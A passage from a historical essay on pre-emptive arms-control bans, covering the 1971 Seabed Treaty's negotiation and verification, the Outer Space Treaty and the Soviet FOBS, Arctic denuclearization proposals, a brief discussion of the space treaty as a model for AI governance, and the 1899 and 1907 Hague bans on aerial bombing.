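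The Joint Chiefs first argued that so little was known about future activity in the oceans that nobody could foresee what the United States would give up under a treaty. They said it was too early to decide whether to put weapons on the seabed, but that the country might one day need to do so to keep its nuclear forces strong. They wrote that the main consideration had to be the risk to possible future programs, and they did not claim that the treaty would stop an existing one.

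They also thought that the United States could not adequately check Soviet compliance by its own means. They expected the ban to favor Moscow, because the Soviet Union had more land on which to deploy missiles and poorer access to the deep ocean.

The Chiefs used their worry about exposing American installations mainly to argue against an inspection article, not against the treaty as a whole. They reasoned that the hard part of verification was finding a suspicious object, and a right to inspect would not help with that. Once a state had found one, international law already let it photograph the object, X-ray it and measure its emissions. An inspection article would add only the right to take the object apart.

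The Joint Chiefs of Staff believed the United States would gain little from a right to inspect seabed installations, because the Soviets had few or none. The United States had more military and commercial installations there than any other country, and might come under pressure to reveal where they were and what they did. If the United States detected a Soviet weapon, it could leave the treaty without revealing how it knew.

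Ware told Laird that this reversed the Pentagon's long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection. It also reversed the usual positions of the two superpowers. Transparency again conflicted with security, but this time the Americans had more to hide. A White House staff paper, *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, described the key issue as whether Washington wanted to ask for less inspection than the Russians would accept.

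According to Keeny and Halperin, the Chiefs' own staff expected to lose the argument over whether to have a treaty, so they concentrated on its terms. They disagreed with the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) on four points.

| | Joint Chiefs | ACDA | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons covered** | Fixed weapons only | All nuclear weapons on the seabed | "Fixed" dropped, submarines exempt |
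| **Seabed near other countries' coasts** | Exempt | Covered | Exempt beneath territorial waters |
| **Width of the exempt zone** | 3 miles | 12 miles | 12 miles |
| **Inspection** | No article | Formal provision | Observation, with inspection generally by agreement |

The draft that Fisher presented in May was close to the Chiefs' position on all four points. The Chiefs had failed to stop the treaty, but they largely set the terms of the opening American offer. They later conceded on the width of the exempt zone and the word "fixed," but neither concession did much to reduce American options for seabed weapons. A wider zone even left the United States more room to deploy them off its own coast. The Chiefs had wanted three miles mainly because of a separate negotiation, in which Washington hoped to trade recognition of 12-mile territorial seas for free passage through straits.

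### Could anyone have detected a breach?

The Chiefs based their doubts about verification on an intelligence estimate of August 1968. Its findings were more mixed than their memorandum implies. An interagency study summarized those findings, and Smith (1969) forwarded the study to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*.

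The intelligence agencies thought the United States could probably detect weapons under the open ocean before a substantial number were ready for use. They saw a reasonably good chance of noticing construction or testing even earlier, although it would be hard to tell that the work was for a seabed weapon. They were considerably less confident about enclosed seas. A small number of missiles in individual capsules would probably escape detection for some time after they became operational, and the chance of finding unattended nuclear mines was minimal.

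Enclosed seas were a serious problem because the Soviet Union claimed several, including the White Sea, as internal waters. The Chiefs warned that Moscow might use its claims to exempt large areas, such as the Sea of Okhotsk. American negotiators tried and failed to settle the question. The treaty measures the 12 miles according to a 1958 convention, and under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects anyone's maritime claims.

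Fisher was more confident in public than the intelligence agencies were in private. He said that a nuclear weapon on the seabed would need a delivery system, a command link, regular maintenance and protection against capture. It would therefore have to be housed in a substantial installation, and other naval powers would probably notice the construction. An observer might then see missile hatches, communications equipment or a crew airlock. He also argued that a country would not break the treaty for a single weapon, so any cheating would be on a large scale.

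This argument works well for missile bases but poorly for mines, which need no hatches or crew. Leonard later confirmed that the treaty covered nuclear mines, so it forbids at least one weapon that American intelligence had almost no hope of finding. A large deployment would have been fairly easy to observe, but a small one would have been hard to detect.

### Why missile submarines made seabed launchers unattractive

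Military planners might want a missile launcher on the ocean floor because an enemy would struggle to find it and destroy it in a surprise attack. But by 1969 both superpowers already had submarines that could hide under water and launch nuclear missiles.

A submarine can also move after an enemy finds it, unlike a fixed launcher. It carries its crew and returns to port for repairs, whereas engineers would have to visit a launcher on the seabed, at pressures tens or hundreds of times greater than at the surface. Someone would also have to guard the launcher in waters open to every navy. Its main advantage would have been that it didn't have to carry an engine or a crew, but Fisher's list of requirements suggests that the savings would have been small.

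The interagency study did not make this comparison, but it found that weapons of mass destruction on the seabed did not appear cost-effective, that the United States had no plans for them, and that neither superpower had much incentive to deploy them. The study also considered it an advantage that a ban would not restrict missile submarines. Those submarines are the most likely reason for these findings.

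The Chiefs' interest in mobile systems is consistent with this. They wanted the treaty to cover only fixed weapons so that the United States could use its technological lead to build vehicles that operated on the seabed. They got only part of what they wanted. The September cable allowed American diplomats to say, if asked, that a vehicle able to travel only in contact with the bottom was not a submersible and so would not share the exemption for ships.

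The military value of a weapon depends on what other weapons a state has. The study warned that less advanced countries might be tempted to put crude nuclear devices on the seabed and use them for blackmail in local conflicts, because this required relatively little technology. The seabed might have been worth using for a country with a few bombs and no missile submarines. The superpowers gave up the option when they had something better and most other countries had no bombs.

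### Low value in place of verification

The American record suggests that the United States could accept poor verification of the Seabed Treaty because a breach would not have mattered much. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that the treaty succeeded partly because outsiders could see a breach.

According to the study, American officials did not expect China to sign, but they were not worried. The United States already had overwhelming power to retaliate, so it would not need seabed weapons of its own to answer China's. The same reasoning applies to a Soviet violation. A handful of hidden missiles would have added little to the hundreds the Soviet Union could already launch, so the United States needed to detect only a force large enough to matter. Such a force would have taken time to install and been easier to notice.

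Leonard said in Geneva that the need for verification "is dependent on the nature of the prohibition." Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a deal needs less detection when *G*, the advantage from successful cheating, is smaller or when *k*, the cost of trying, is larger. In the first version of the earlier invented example, raising *k* from 1 to 3 cuts the required detection rate from about 22 percent to zero. For seabed launchers, *G* was small and *k* was large.

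Nuclear testing is a check on this interpretation, because the United States took the opposite position on it at the same conference. It publicly supported banning all nuclear tests, but only with on-site inspections. Tests were not obviously harder to observe than seabed weapons. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions from far away, although Nigeria's delegate noted that experts still saw a gap in what the instruments could identify.

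The main difference was what the United States would have to give up under each ban. The study listed underground tests as necessary for developing antimissile weapons and missiles with several warheads, both of which the United States planned to build. Some officials valued the demand for inspections because they expected Moscow to reject it, which would allow American testing to continue. A government with much to lose from a ban therefore has reasons besides detecting violations to demand strict verification.

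Weak verification rules were tolerable while seabed weapons had little military value, but they would have become dangerous if a new technology had made seabed launchers much better than submarines. The American draft therefore provided for a conference after five years to consider new technology and whether verification needed strengthening. The intelligence agencies also thought that a state wishing to escape the treaty would probably prepare in secret and then withdraw openly. Inspectors might have discovered the preparations, but the treaty would have let the state leave on three months' notice.

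### Oil, minerals and fish

A lot of money was plainly at stake in the seabed, although the usual explanation also says there was little. Pardo's proposal was as much about wealth as about weapons. Malta's item on the General Assembly's agenda in 1967 combined peaceful use of the seabed with the use of its resources "in the interests of mankind." According to the United Nations' *The problem of the prevention of an arms race on the sea-bed*, the Assembly's main concern was an international regime that would share the benefits among all countries.

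Deep-sea technology seemed to be advancing quickly. Barry (1972), in *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971*, wrote that new materials might allow submarines to work at 20,000 feet and that nuclear power could keep them at their maximum depth for long periods. Companies and governments could hope to reach minerals that had been too deep.

The treaty survived this interest because it did not restrict business on the seabed. Oil companies could drill, mining companies could prospect and fishing fleets could trawl as before. None of them sold nuclear missile launchers for the ocean floor, and no defense contractor had an order for one. The absence of commercial stakes therefore needs a narrower definition, because a ban depends more on whether anyone expects to earn money from the thing it forbids than on whether anyone earns money from other activity in the same place.

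Commerce did not stop the seabed ban, but it affected the negotiations over inspection and boundaries and gave governments another reason to make verification weak. The interagency study warned that inspectors might learn industrial secrets from civilian work on the seabed. In Geneva, Fisher cited the growing number of scientific and commercial uses as one reason why states could not open every installation to inspection, as the 1967 treaty on outer space had done for the Moon. The final text says that verification must respect the rights of coastal states to explore and exploit their continental shelves.

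Boundaries were harder to agree on because a line drawn for weapons might affect who owned the fish and oil. Some Latin American countries claimed waters out to 200 miles. El Salvador and Peru cast the only two votes against the treaty in the General Assembly, while Ecuador and France abstained. Peru was then in a long dispute with the United States over fishing, so its objection probably had more to do with the treaty's 12-mile line than with nuclear weapons. The negotiators' solution was a clause protecting everyone's maritime claims. According to an American cable, the idea came from a similar provision in the Antarctic Treaty.

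The American government had its own conflict between business and defense. In November 1969, Laird wrote to the Secretary of the Interior that some leases to exploit the offshore seabed might endanger national security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Oceans Policy*. When Kissinger read that the departments had still not settled their differences over seabed boundaries, he wrote "Why?" in the margin. The weapons treaty could go ahead during these disputes because it did not try to settle them.

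### Did the treaty ban what nobody wanted?

Critics at the time thought the superpowers had chosen an easy subject. TIME's *Hands Beneath the Sea* reported in October 1969 that the proposed treaty was much less important than the partial test ban of 1963 or the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The negotiators boasted that they had saved two-thirds of the earth's surface from the arms race, but the article pointed out that people lived on the other third. At the United Nations, a delegate complained that the Geneva committee had spent much of its session on the seabed and ignored or barely touched more relevant nuclear disarmament measures.

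Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden in Geneva for twelve years, made the best-known version of the wider argument behind these complaints in *The Game of Disarmament: How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race* (1976). In a talk published by Uppsala University (2026), a former colleague recalls that Myrdal always treated the arms race as an enterprise the two superpowers ran together. On this view, one would expect them to jointly draft a treaty that required neither to give up a weapon. Myrdal had been pressing for a much harder measure, a ban on all nuclear tests, and Sweden submitted a draft treaty for one in the spring of 1969, while the superpowers exchanged seabed drafts.

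American papers give this criticism considerable support. Gerard Smith, who directed ACDA, asked Kissinger on March 12, 1969, for authority to propose a specific ban. In a second note, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1969), he explained that the seabed was "the only ENDC item that appears to be negotiable." The other leading items before the ENDC, the Geneva committee, were the test ban and a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons. Either would have limited what the superpowers were building or might want to build. Officials expected the Soviets to reject both on-site inspection of tests and a halt to production.

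According to the interagency study, a seabed agreement would give the committee a suitable subject to debate and could reduce pressure for "premature" agreement on harder issues, such as a test ban. It might also help win support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers had promised to pursue disarmament. So even if the seabed treaty prevented nothing, it had political value to both superpowers.

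This weakens the treaty as evidence that pre-emptive bans work. The superpowers chose it from a list of possible agreements because it required them to give up the least. Treaties chosen this way will usually last, but they provide little evidence about what would happen with a weapon that states want.

The reply to the critics is that the American military did want the option to deploy. To keep it, the Chiefs were prepared to oppose a president's initiative, and they asked for exemptions that would preserve parts of that option. The interagency study also listed as a disadvantage that a treaty would politically close off large areas the United States might later need. Governments could not know in 1969 that nobody would ever find a good use for seabed missiles, and Barry and others expected rapid progress in working at great depths.

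The reply is correct but limited. The United States had little to give up by the stricter tests of military value: budgets, prototypes and plans. The study found no present plans or programs, and the Chiefs said that current programs were not the issue. Armed forces generally prefer to keep options open, and the Chiefs lost nothing by saying so. The treaty also left the option partly intact, since the United States could still do research, deploy weapons within 12 miles of its own coast, and withdraw if circumstances changed.

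The critics were therefore mostly right about 1969, but the Chiefs had a reasonable point about the future. The treaty's main effect may have been to discourage anyone from starting a program. A contractor with a design for a seabed launcher would have had to persuade a government to pay for it and to break or leave the treaty. Fisher and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, both said that it was easier to keep an arms race out of a new place than to stop one already under way. Nobody can now tell how many such programs there would have been without the treaty, but the cost studies suggest few.

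Review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 all judged the treaty effective, but this does not settle the question, because with so little inspection they could not have ruled out a small violation. Their confidence must have rested partly on the belief that nobody had a reason to cheat. According to FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Conference on Disarmament decided in 1992 that further reviews were unnecessary.

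## Outer space and the Arctic

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans military bases, weapons tests and maneuvers on the Moon, as the Antarctic Treaty does in Antarctica, but in orbit it bans only weapons of mass destruction, as the Seabed Treaty does on the seabed. People have suggested copying the Antarctic Treaty in the Arctic since 1959, without success. Armed forces were already using both orbit and the Arctic when these bans were proposed, so the two cases show how much can still be banned after military use has begun.

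### Article IV

In Article IV of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), states promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies, or anywhere else in space. They also promise to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes." That phrase does not apply to orbit, so spy satellites and conventional weapons are legal there. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out that ballistic missiles, even with nuclear warheads, may also legally pass through space on the way to their targets.

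| | Moon and other celestial bodies | Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons of mass destruction** | Banned | Banned |
| **Conventional weapons** | Tests banned, peaceful use only | Allowed |
| **Military bases and maneuvers** | Banned | Allowed |
| **Inspection** | Visits by arrangement | No provision |

The United States wanted the same unrestricted access to bases on the Moon that it had in Antarctica. The Soviet Union argued that surprise visits could be dangerous and insisted on reciprocity and advance notice. *A Celestial Magna Carta* (2025), Buono's chapter in a history of American space policy, reports that Washington accepted the Soviet terms in exchange for Moscow dropping its demand for equal access to satellite tracking stations in other countries. Neither side asked to inspect satellites. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, American negotiators had instructions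 to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

### Why the line fell where it did

The United States already relied on spy satellites when it began to consider a ban on bombs in orbit. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), President Kennedy warned that talks on disarmament and space raised questions about which uses of space were legitimate, and about satellite reconnaissance in particular. He ordered a committee of officials to study the problem, and it unanimously opposed a ban. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) explains that defense officials feared inspectors would learn too much about the satellites. The agency that ran them was secret until 1992. Without inspectors, however, the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit.

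Kennedy overruled the committee. He asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case, and in October 1962 he approved a ban without it. The Soviets were also wary of inspection. In September 1963 an American official privately told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would not demand it, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko soon publicly offered a ban. The UN General Assembly adopted the ban in October as a non-binding resolution, and the 1967 treaty made it binding.

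American officials defended this arrangement by distinguishing military uses of space from aggressive ones. They argued that a spy satellite was military but helped to keep the peace, whereas a bomb in orbit was aggressive. By the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union had useful spy satellites of its own and stopped objecting to American ones. India later called it disastrous that the treaty would not cover conventional weapons, but the two countries that could put things in orbit did not want a wider ban.

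There is good evidence from before the ban that orbital bombs had little military value. *The Cosmic Bomb* (Buono, 2025) quotes a 1955 National Security Council report that found satellites would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 Donald Quarles, who had objected to an early treaty on Antarctica, forbade the Air Force even to consider orbital bombing in its plans. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara later explained some of the drawbacks (US Department of Defense, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). An orbiting bomb gives the enemy extra warning and a chance to destroy it. The United States had about 40 bomber bases, so an attacker would have needed many warheads in orbit to destroy them all.

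Some people disagreed. The Air Force commissioned studies of orbital weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that such weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines. They also thought a ban would let the Soviets develop the weapons secretly without fear that the United States would overtake them. But Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of deterrence, objected because he thought bombs in orbit might make a surprise attack less tempting, and that people wanted to ban them as a test of resolve without asking whether the ban would make anyone safer.

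Buono attributes the ban partly to a long tradition of treating space as a sanctuary and to the outcry over Starfish Prime, a July 1962 test in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. According to Porteous, the explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The outcry probably helped Kennedy overrule his advisers. But military value, unlike a belief in sanctuary, explains why the treaty protects the Moon so much better than orbit, where most space activity takes place. Both superpowers had satellites they wanted to keep, and neither had a base on the Moon.

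### Living without verification

The Joint Chiefs accepted the 1967 treaty but warned that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. The Johnson administration largely agreed about the facts. According to a February 1967 memo, the United States could easily detect satellites in low orbits, but a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The Air Force had planned a spacecraft that could approach satellites and perhaps carry a detector for nuclear material, but the program lost its funding and the spacecraft never flew.

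The administration nevertheless told the Senate that its capabilities were sufficient. It argued that one hidden bomb would not upset the strategic balance and that a force large enough to matter would be hard to conceal, the same reasoning used for the seabed two years later. The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 0. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Earle Wheeler, assured senators that American military work in space would probably double, partly because the country would need more reconnaissance to watch for violations.

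### The Soviet orbital missile

Two days before the Outer Space Treaty was signed in January 1967, the Soviet Union carried out the first fully successful test of the fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. The weapon came close to violating the treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and then falls toward its target. FOBS put its warhead into orbit about 100 miles up and fired a rocket to slow it down before it had circled the Earth once. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north.

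McNamara announced the tests that November and played down the threat. FOBS was much less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead. He thought its most likely purpose was to hit American bombers before they could take off, and a new radar would restore the roughly 15 minutes of warning they needed. The United States had considered building such a weapon some years earlier and decided against it.

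McNamara also argued that the tests did not break the treaty, because the vehicles carried no nuclear weapons and came down before completing an orbit, and because the treaty did not prohibit developing a weapon. State Department officials, who had not been told about the announcement, objected that the treaty had no provision about complete orbits, but the administration overruled them. The department later went further than McNamara and said that even a test with a live warhead would have been legal, because the treaty was meant to cover weapons stationed in orbit more permanently.

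The State Department's first reading was closer to the treaty's text, which forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit and sets no minimum number of circuits. The Space Review attributes the lenient interpretation mainly to politics, because Washington needed Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington also gave up little by conceding the point, since FOBS added little to the threat from other Soviet missiles.

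The Soviet Union deployed FOBS in 1968 and stopped testing it in 1971, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. It never put a warhead into orbit. Buono cites a 1991 Russian military report that linked the program's slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defense, which left FOBS with little to evade. If that explanation is right, the treaty did not stop the weapon, though it may have discouraged the Soviets from developing a version that stayed in orbit.

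### Anti-satellite weapons and the allegation of 2024

Article IV does not stop a state from shooting down satellites with conventional weapons. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, and the United States destroyed one of its failed spy satellites in 2008. India destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, and Russia did the same in 2021. An older study on the Federation of American Scientists website covers the American and Soviet talks of 1977 to 1979 on limiting these weapons. According to the study, anti-satellite weapons matter more when the satellites they threaten matter more, and by that measure they are far more important now than in 1967.

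The same change has given nuclear weapons in orbit a new purpose. In 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. President Putin denied it. Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on the subject proposed by the United States and Japan. Breaking Defense reported that this was the first time the Council had taken up security in outer space. If McNamara's interpretation still holds, developing such a weapon on the ground would not violate the treaty, though putting it in orbit clearly would.

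The 1960s argument against orbital bombs, that missiles could hit targets on Earth better, does not apply to a weapon for destroying satellites. Porteous cites a Defense Department study that found a single low-yield explosion at high altitude could, within weeks to months, disable every low-orbit satellite not specially protected against radiation. About 90 percent of satellites are in low orbit, and most belong to companies that have saved money by using less protection. A country less dependent on satellites than its rival might find such a weapon useful, although the weapon would also destroy that country's own satellites and those of its friends.

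This makes the lack of verification more serious. In the first version of the earlier invented example, doubling *G*, the advantage from successful cheating, from 40 to 80 raises the required detection rate from about 22 percent to about 67 percent. One hidden bomb was tolerable when it would have added little to the Soviet arsenal, but one may be enough to ruin low orbit. But a state could do this without stationing a bomb in space. Starfish Prime was launched on a rocket from a Pacific island, and the treaty would not prevent a country from keeping a similar rocket ready on the ground.

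Porteous wants satellites that can inspect other satellites, and advance notice of any spacecraft with nuclear material on board. She argues that the remaining obstacles are political, because modern sensors can detect nuclear material from significant distances. This seems too optimistic. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so an inspecting satellite would have to come close, and governments have military satellites they do not want others to approach.

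The number of satellites is also a problem. One of Kennedy's advisers thought there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit. There are now thousands of satellites, many of them in commercial constellations. Golden Dome, the American missile defense plan that President Trump announced in May 2025, would add interceptors designed to destroy missiles from orbit. Article IV allows these weapons as long as they are not nuclear, but a rival would have to trust that none of them carried a nuclear warhead.

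Commercial stakes in orbit are very high, but they mostly support the ban on nuclear weapons there. A satellite company would lose its business if a nuclear weapon exploded in orbit, and it earns nothing from the right to put one there. Interceptors are different because contractors can expect to make money building them.

### Proposals for the Arctic

The Arctic is as cold and remote as Antarctica, and several of the same countries are active in both. Musto recounts that in late 1959 an American editorial suggested an Arctic treaty like Antarctica's would make it harder for the superpowers to fire missiles at each other. Most later proposals called only for denuclearization. In *A Proposal for an Arctic Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, Axworthy traces the first such proposal for the whole region to a 1964 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1977 the Inuit Circumpolar Council,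 which represents Inuit across several countries, called for a ban on nuclear tests and devices in the Arctic. Ten years later, in Murmansk, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a "zone of peace" with a nuclear-free area in northern Europe and limits on naval activity nearby.

Axworthy wants negotiators to start from the Antarctic Treaty, though he acknowledges that the Arctic is mostly ocean and has a permanent population. He cites a 2010 survey of more than 9,000 people in the eight Arctic countries. Support for a nuclear-free Arctic was lowest in the two countries that would have to give something up, the United States (47 percent) and Russia (56 percent), compared with 83 percent in Sweden and 82 percent in Norway.

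### Why the Antarctic model fits badly

Musto's first reason is that the Arctic includes Russian and American territory. Governments could set aside the disputed claims in Antarctica because almost nobody lived there and no country's security depended on holding the land. Russia could not do the same with its northern coast. An Antarctic-style right to inspect anything at any time would let foreign observers into naval bases on Russian soil.

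The Arctic also has nuclear weapons already. Russian and American nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades, and Russia bases missile submarines there that can hide under the ice. The Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in the 1950s, before the Antarctic Treaty. Copying that treaty would not remove the submarines, because it leaves rights on the high seas untouched. A treaty that did remove them would be disarmament, and Russia would lose part of the force it relies on to deter an attack. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian members of parliament that a nuclear-free Arctic would probably be the last step before getting rid of nuclear weapons everywhere.

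Finally, Musto cites commercial interest. As the ice melts, ships can use new routes and companies can reach more oil and gas. Russia and the United States have increased their military activity in response, and China wants secure shipping routes through the region. Commercial interest came too late to explain why the early proposals failed, but it makes a new proposal less likely to succeed. In 2008 the five states that border the Arctic Ocean declared that they saw no need for a comprehensive new legal regime there.

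The comparison with Antarctica shows that a harsh climate and a small number of capable states are not enough to keep a region out of military use. Only two of the eight Arctic countries have nuclear weapons, so few governments would have to give any up. The effects of ownership and existing weapons are harder to separate from the effect of location. The shortest route for missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union crossed the Arctic, so both would have wanted radars and bases there even if nobody had owned the land. Few military routes crossed Antarctica. An Arctic treaty signed before the first bases and submarines arrived would have been easier to negotiate, but it would still have required both countries to give up much more than they did in Antarctica.

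MacDonald, in *A Menu of Arctic Specific Confidence Building and Arms Control Measures* (2024), argues instead that the proposals failed mainly because they did not include smaller steps to build trust first, such as regular meetings between military leaders. Arctic states began such meetings in 2011 and 2012, but they broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. More contact might reduce the risk of accidents, but a lack of trust is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because Russia kept its missile submarines in the Arctic even in the 1990s, when its relations with the West were much better.

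The more modest proposals cover only what armed forces are not yet using. APLN's *A Nuclear Weapon Free Zone and the Pursuit of Cooperative Security* (2020) suggests a treaty to keep the surface of the Arctic Ocean non-militarized, as it is now, while efforts to reduce nuclear weapons continue separately. This resembles the space agreement, in which the superpowers kept their satellites but agreed not to militarize the Moon.

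### Verity Harding's proposal for AI

Verity Harding, a DeepMind researcher and Cambridge fellow, argues that the Outer Space Treaty offers a roadmap for international cooperation on AI. According to Quartz, she points out that governments agreed to it when the world was at least as dangerous as it is now. She also admires its modest scope. Negotiators settled what they could and had a basic framework in place before anyone landed on the Moon.

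The history supports her on both points. The superpowers signed the treaty during the Vietnam War, and it led to four more agreements on space between 1968 and 1984, including rules on rescuing astronauts and paying for damage. Kennedy's decision to accept a ban without inspection is also relevant to AI, since waiting for perfect verification could have meant no agreement.

The Outer Space Treaty was strictest where states were doing the least. Quartz contrasts vague statements of AI ethics with the treaty's firm ban on military bases and weapons tests, but that ban covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. Military AI is more like orbit in the 1960s than like the Moon, because armed forces already use it and don't want to give it up. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation raised a similar objection in Quartz, saying that algorithms are already everywhere and that businesses increasingly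 depend on them. A treaty on the space model could still ban particular uses of AI that no country has adopted and few want, but it would leave most existing uses alone.

Khan also thinks any AI treaty would need a body that can update the rules as technology changes. The Outer Space Treaty has no such body. When FOBS made it unclear what counted as placing a weapon in orbit, the American Secretary of Defense answered the question at a press conference, in a way that suited his government at the time. AI systems change faster than missiles did, so such disputes would probably come up more often.

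## Bombing from the air, 1899 to 1914

The treaties on Antarctica, the seabed and the Moon each cover a place with a boundary. In 1899, 26 governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping bombs from the air, which could happen anywhere. The ban lasted five years, and nobody broke it. But when governments voted on renewing it in 1907, France, Germany and Russia, which led the world in military aircraft, opposed it.

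### The debate of 1899

Tsar Nicholas II called the 1899 Hague Conference to discuss the rising cost of armaments, and Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (Hull, 1908) records the arguments. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia said that armies already had enough ways to injure an enemy. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands feared that balloons would one day drop gas on troops, who could not guard against it, and compared such attacks to treachery. A French general warned that bombs from balloons might hit civilians. A subcommission voted almost unanimously for the permanent ban.

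A week later the American military delegate, Captain William Crozier, who had voted for the ban, asked for it to be limited to five years. He argued that it made sense to forbid bombing from the balloons of 1899, which could not be steered and carried very little, so their bombs would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But a better aircraft might strike at the decisive point of a battle, end the fighting sooner and spare people elsewhere. Nobody yet knew which qualities would prevail, so Crozier wanted governments to keep their action "within the limits of our knowledge." Britain and France supported him. Gilinsky proposed ten years instead but lost, and the delegates adopted the five-year ban unanimously.

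Crozier called this a humanitarian argument, but Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, thinks the delegates cared mainly about military usefulness. Balloons had a poor record as bombers. In 1849 Austria sent small ones carrying bombs against Venice, and by most accounts the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Royse found no attempt in the half century before the conference, so states lost nothing of military value by giving up balloon bombing.

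Steerable aircraft looked more promising. After the scientist Samuel Langley's steam-powered model flew about three-quarters of a mile in 1896, the U.S. government had given him $50,000 to build an airplane that could carry a person. In Germany, Count Zeppelin was already building his first airship. The German delegate had suggested a five-year limit before Crozier did. Russia's airship projects had failed, which may be why it wanted a permanent ban.

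Royse wrote to prove that states never give up an effective weapon, so his account of their motives calls for some caution. But the speeches support him on the main point. Crozier told the other delegates that whenever they had left a weapon unrestricted, it was to protect its effectiveness, "even at the risk of increasing suffering." Several delegates were probably sincere about protecting civilians, but Russia was the only one of the larger powers that wanted to give up steerable aircraft for good.

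### What the ban covered and whom it bound

*Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, in the International Committee of the Red Cross's treaty database, prohibited launching projectiles and explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature." It applied only in a war between states that had joined, and it did not restrict building aircraft, training crews or testing bombs.

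The Dutch government's Treaty Database holds the official list of parties under *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. It lists ratifications by 23 states, including France, Germany, Russia, Italy, Japan and Austria-Hungary. Britain is not on the list, although its delegate had supported Crozier. The database gives the expiry date as September 4, 1905, five years after the declaration took effect. Hull counts from the signing and puts the expiry in July 1904.

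The ban had only one real test. Russia and Japan had both ratified it before they went to war in 1904, and neither bombed the other from the air. But they had only balloons without engines and would almost certainly have lost any they sent over enemy lines, so the ban prohibited something they could hardly have done.

### The vote of 1907

By the time of the second Hague conference, airships could fly where their crews wanted. The French airship *Patrie* could carry about 1,000 pounds of bombs and had a range of 140 miles. During the conference, news reached The Hague that the French prime minister and war minister had spent two hours flying over Paris in the *Patrie*. The Wright brothers had flown an airplane in 1903, though its military value was still uncertain.

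Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years. Britain moved to extend it until the end of a third peace conference, and the delegates adopted this version by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Most of the countries in the majority had few aircraft or none. The Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* shows which great powers then joined.

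| | 1899 declaration | Vote in 1907 | 1907 declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | Ratified | Against | Did not sign |
| **Germany** | Ratified | Against | Did not sign |
| **Russia** | Ratified | Against | Did not sign |
| **Italy** | Ratified | For | Did not sign |
| **Japan** | Ratified | Abstained | Did not sign |
| **Austria-Hungary** | Ratified | For | Signed, never ratified |
| **United States** | Signed | For | Ratified 1909 |
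| **Britain** | Did not sign | For | Ratified 1909 |

Russia's change of position was the most striking. In 1899 it had wanted a permanent ban because armies already had enough weapons. In 1907 its delegate argued that bombs from the air would probably do no more damage than ordinary artillery. By then, according to Royse, only France and Germany had stronger air forces than Russia.

Britain moved the other way because its navy could protect it from invasion but could not stop an airship from flying over it, so it had more to lose from bombing than most. Japan, which had almost no aircraft, said it saw little use in accepting a ban with some powers when it would still have to develop air weapons against the others. Germany said it would accept the ban only if everyone did, which at least one German legal scholar regarded as a polite refusal.

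Italy tried to ban only the kind of bombing it feared. It proposed banning bombing from balloons that could not be steered or had no crew, but allowing it from steerable airships. The Alps gave northern Italy some protection against airships, which could not climb high with a full load, but a favorable wind might carry a cheap unmanned balloon over them. Italy was also building its own airships.

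The air powers offered a rule on targets instead. Article 25 of the Hague rules on land warfare already prohibited bombarding undefended towns, and the conference added the words "by whatever means" to make clear that it covered aircraft. This let France, Germany, Italy and Russia say that they had restricted air warfare while keeping the right to wage it.

### Libya and the First World War

On November 1, 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya, Italian lieutenant Giulio Gavotti dropped four small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions near Tripoli. This was the first bombing from an airplane, and it did little damage. It did not breach the declaration, because Italy had never signed it and the Ottoman Empire had signed but not ratified it.

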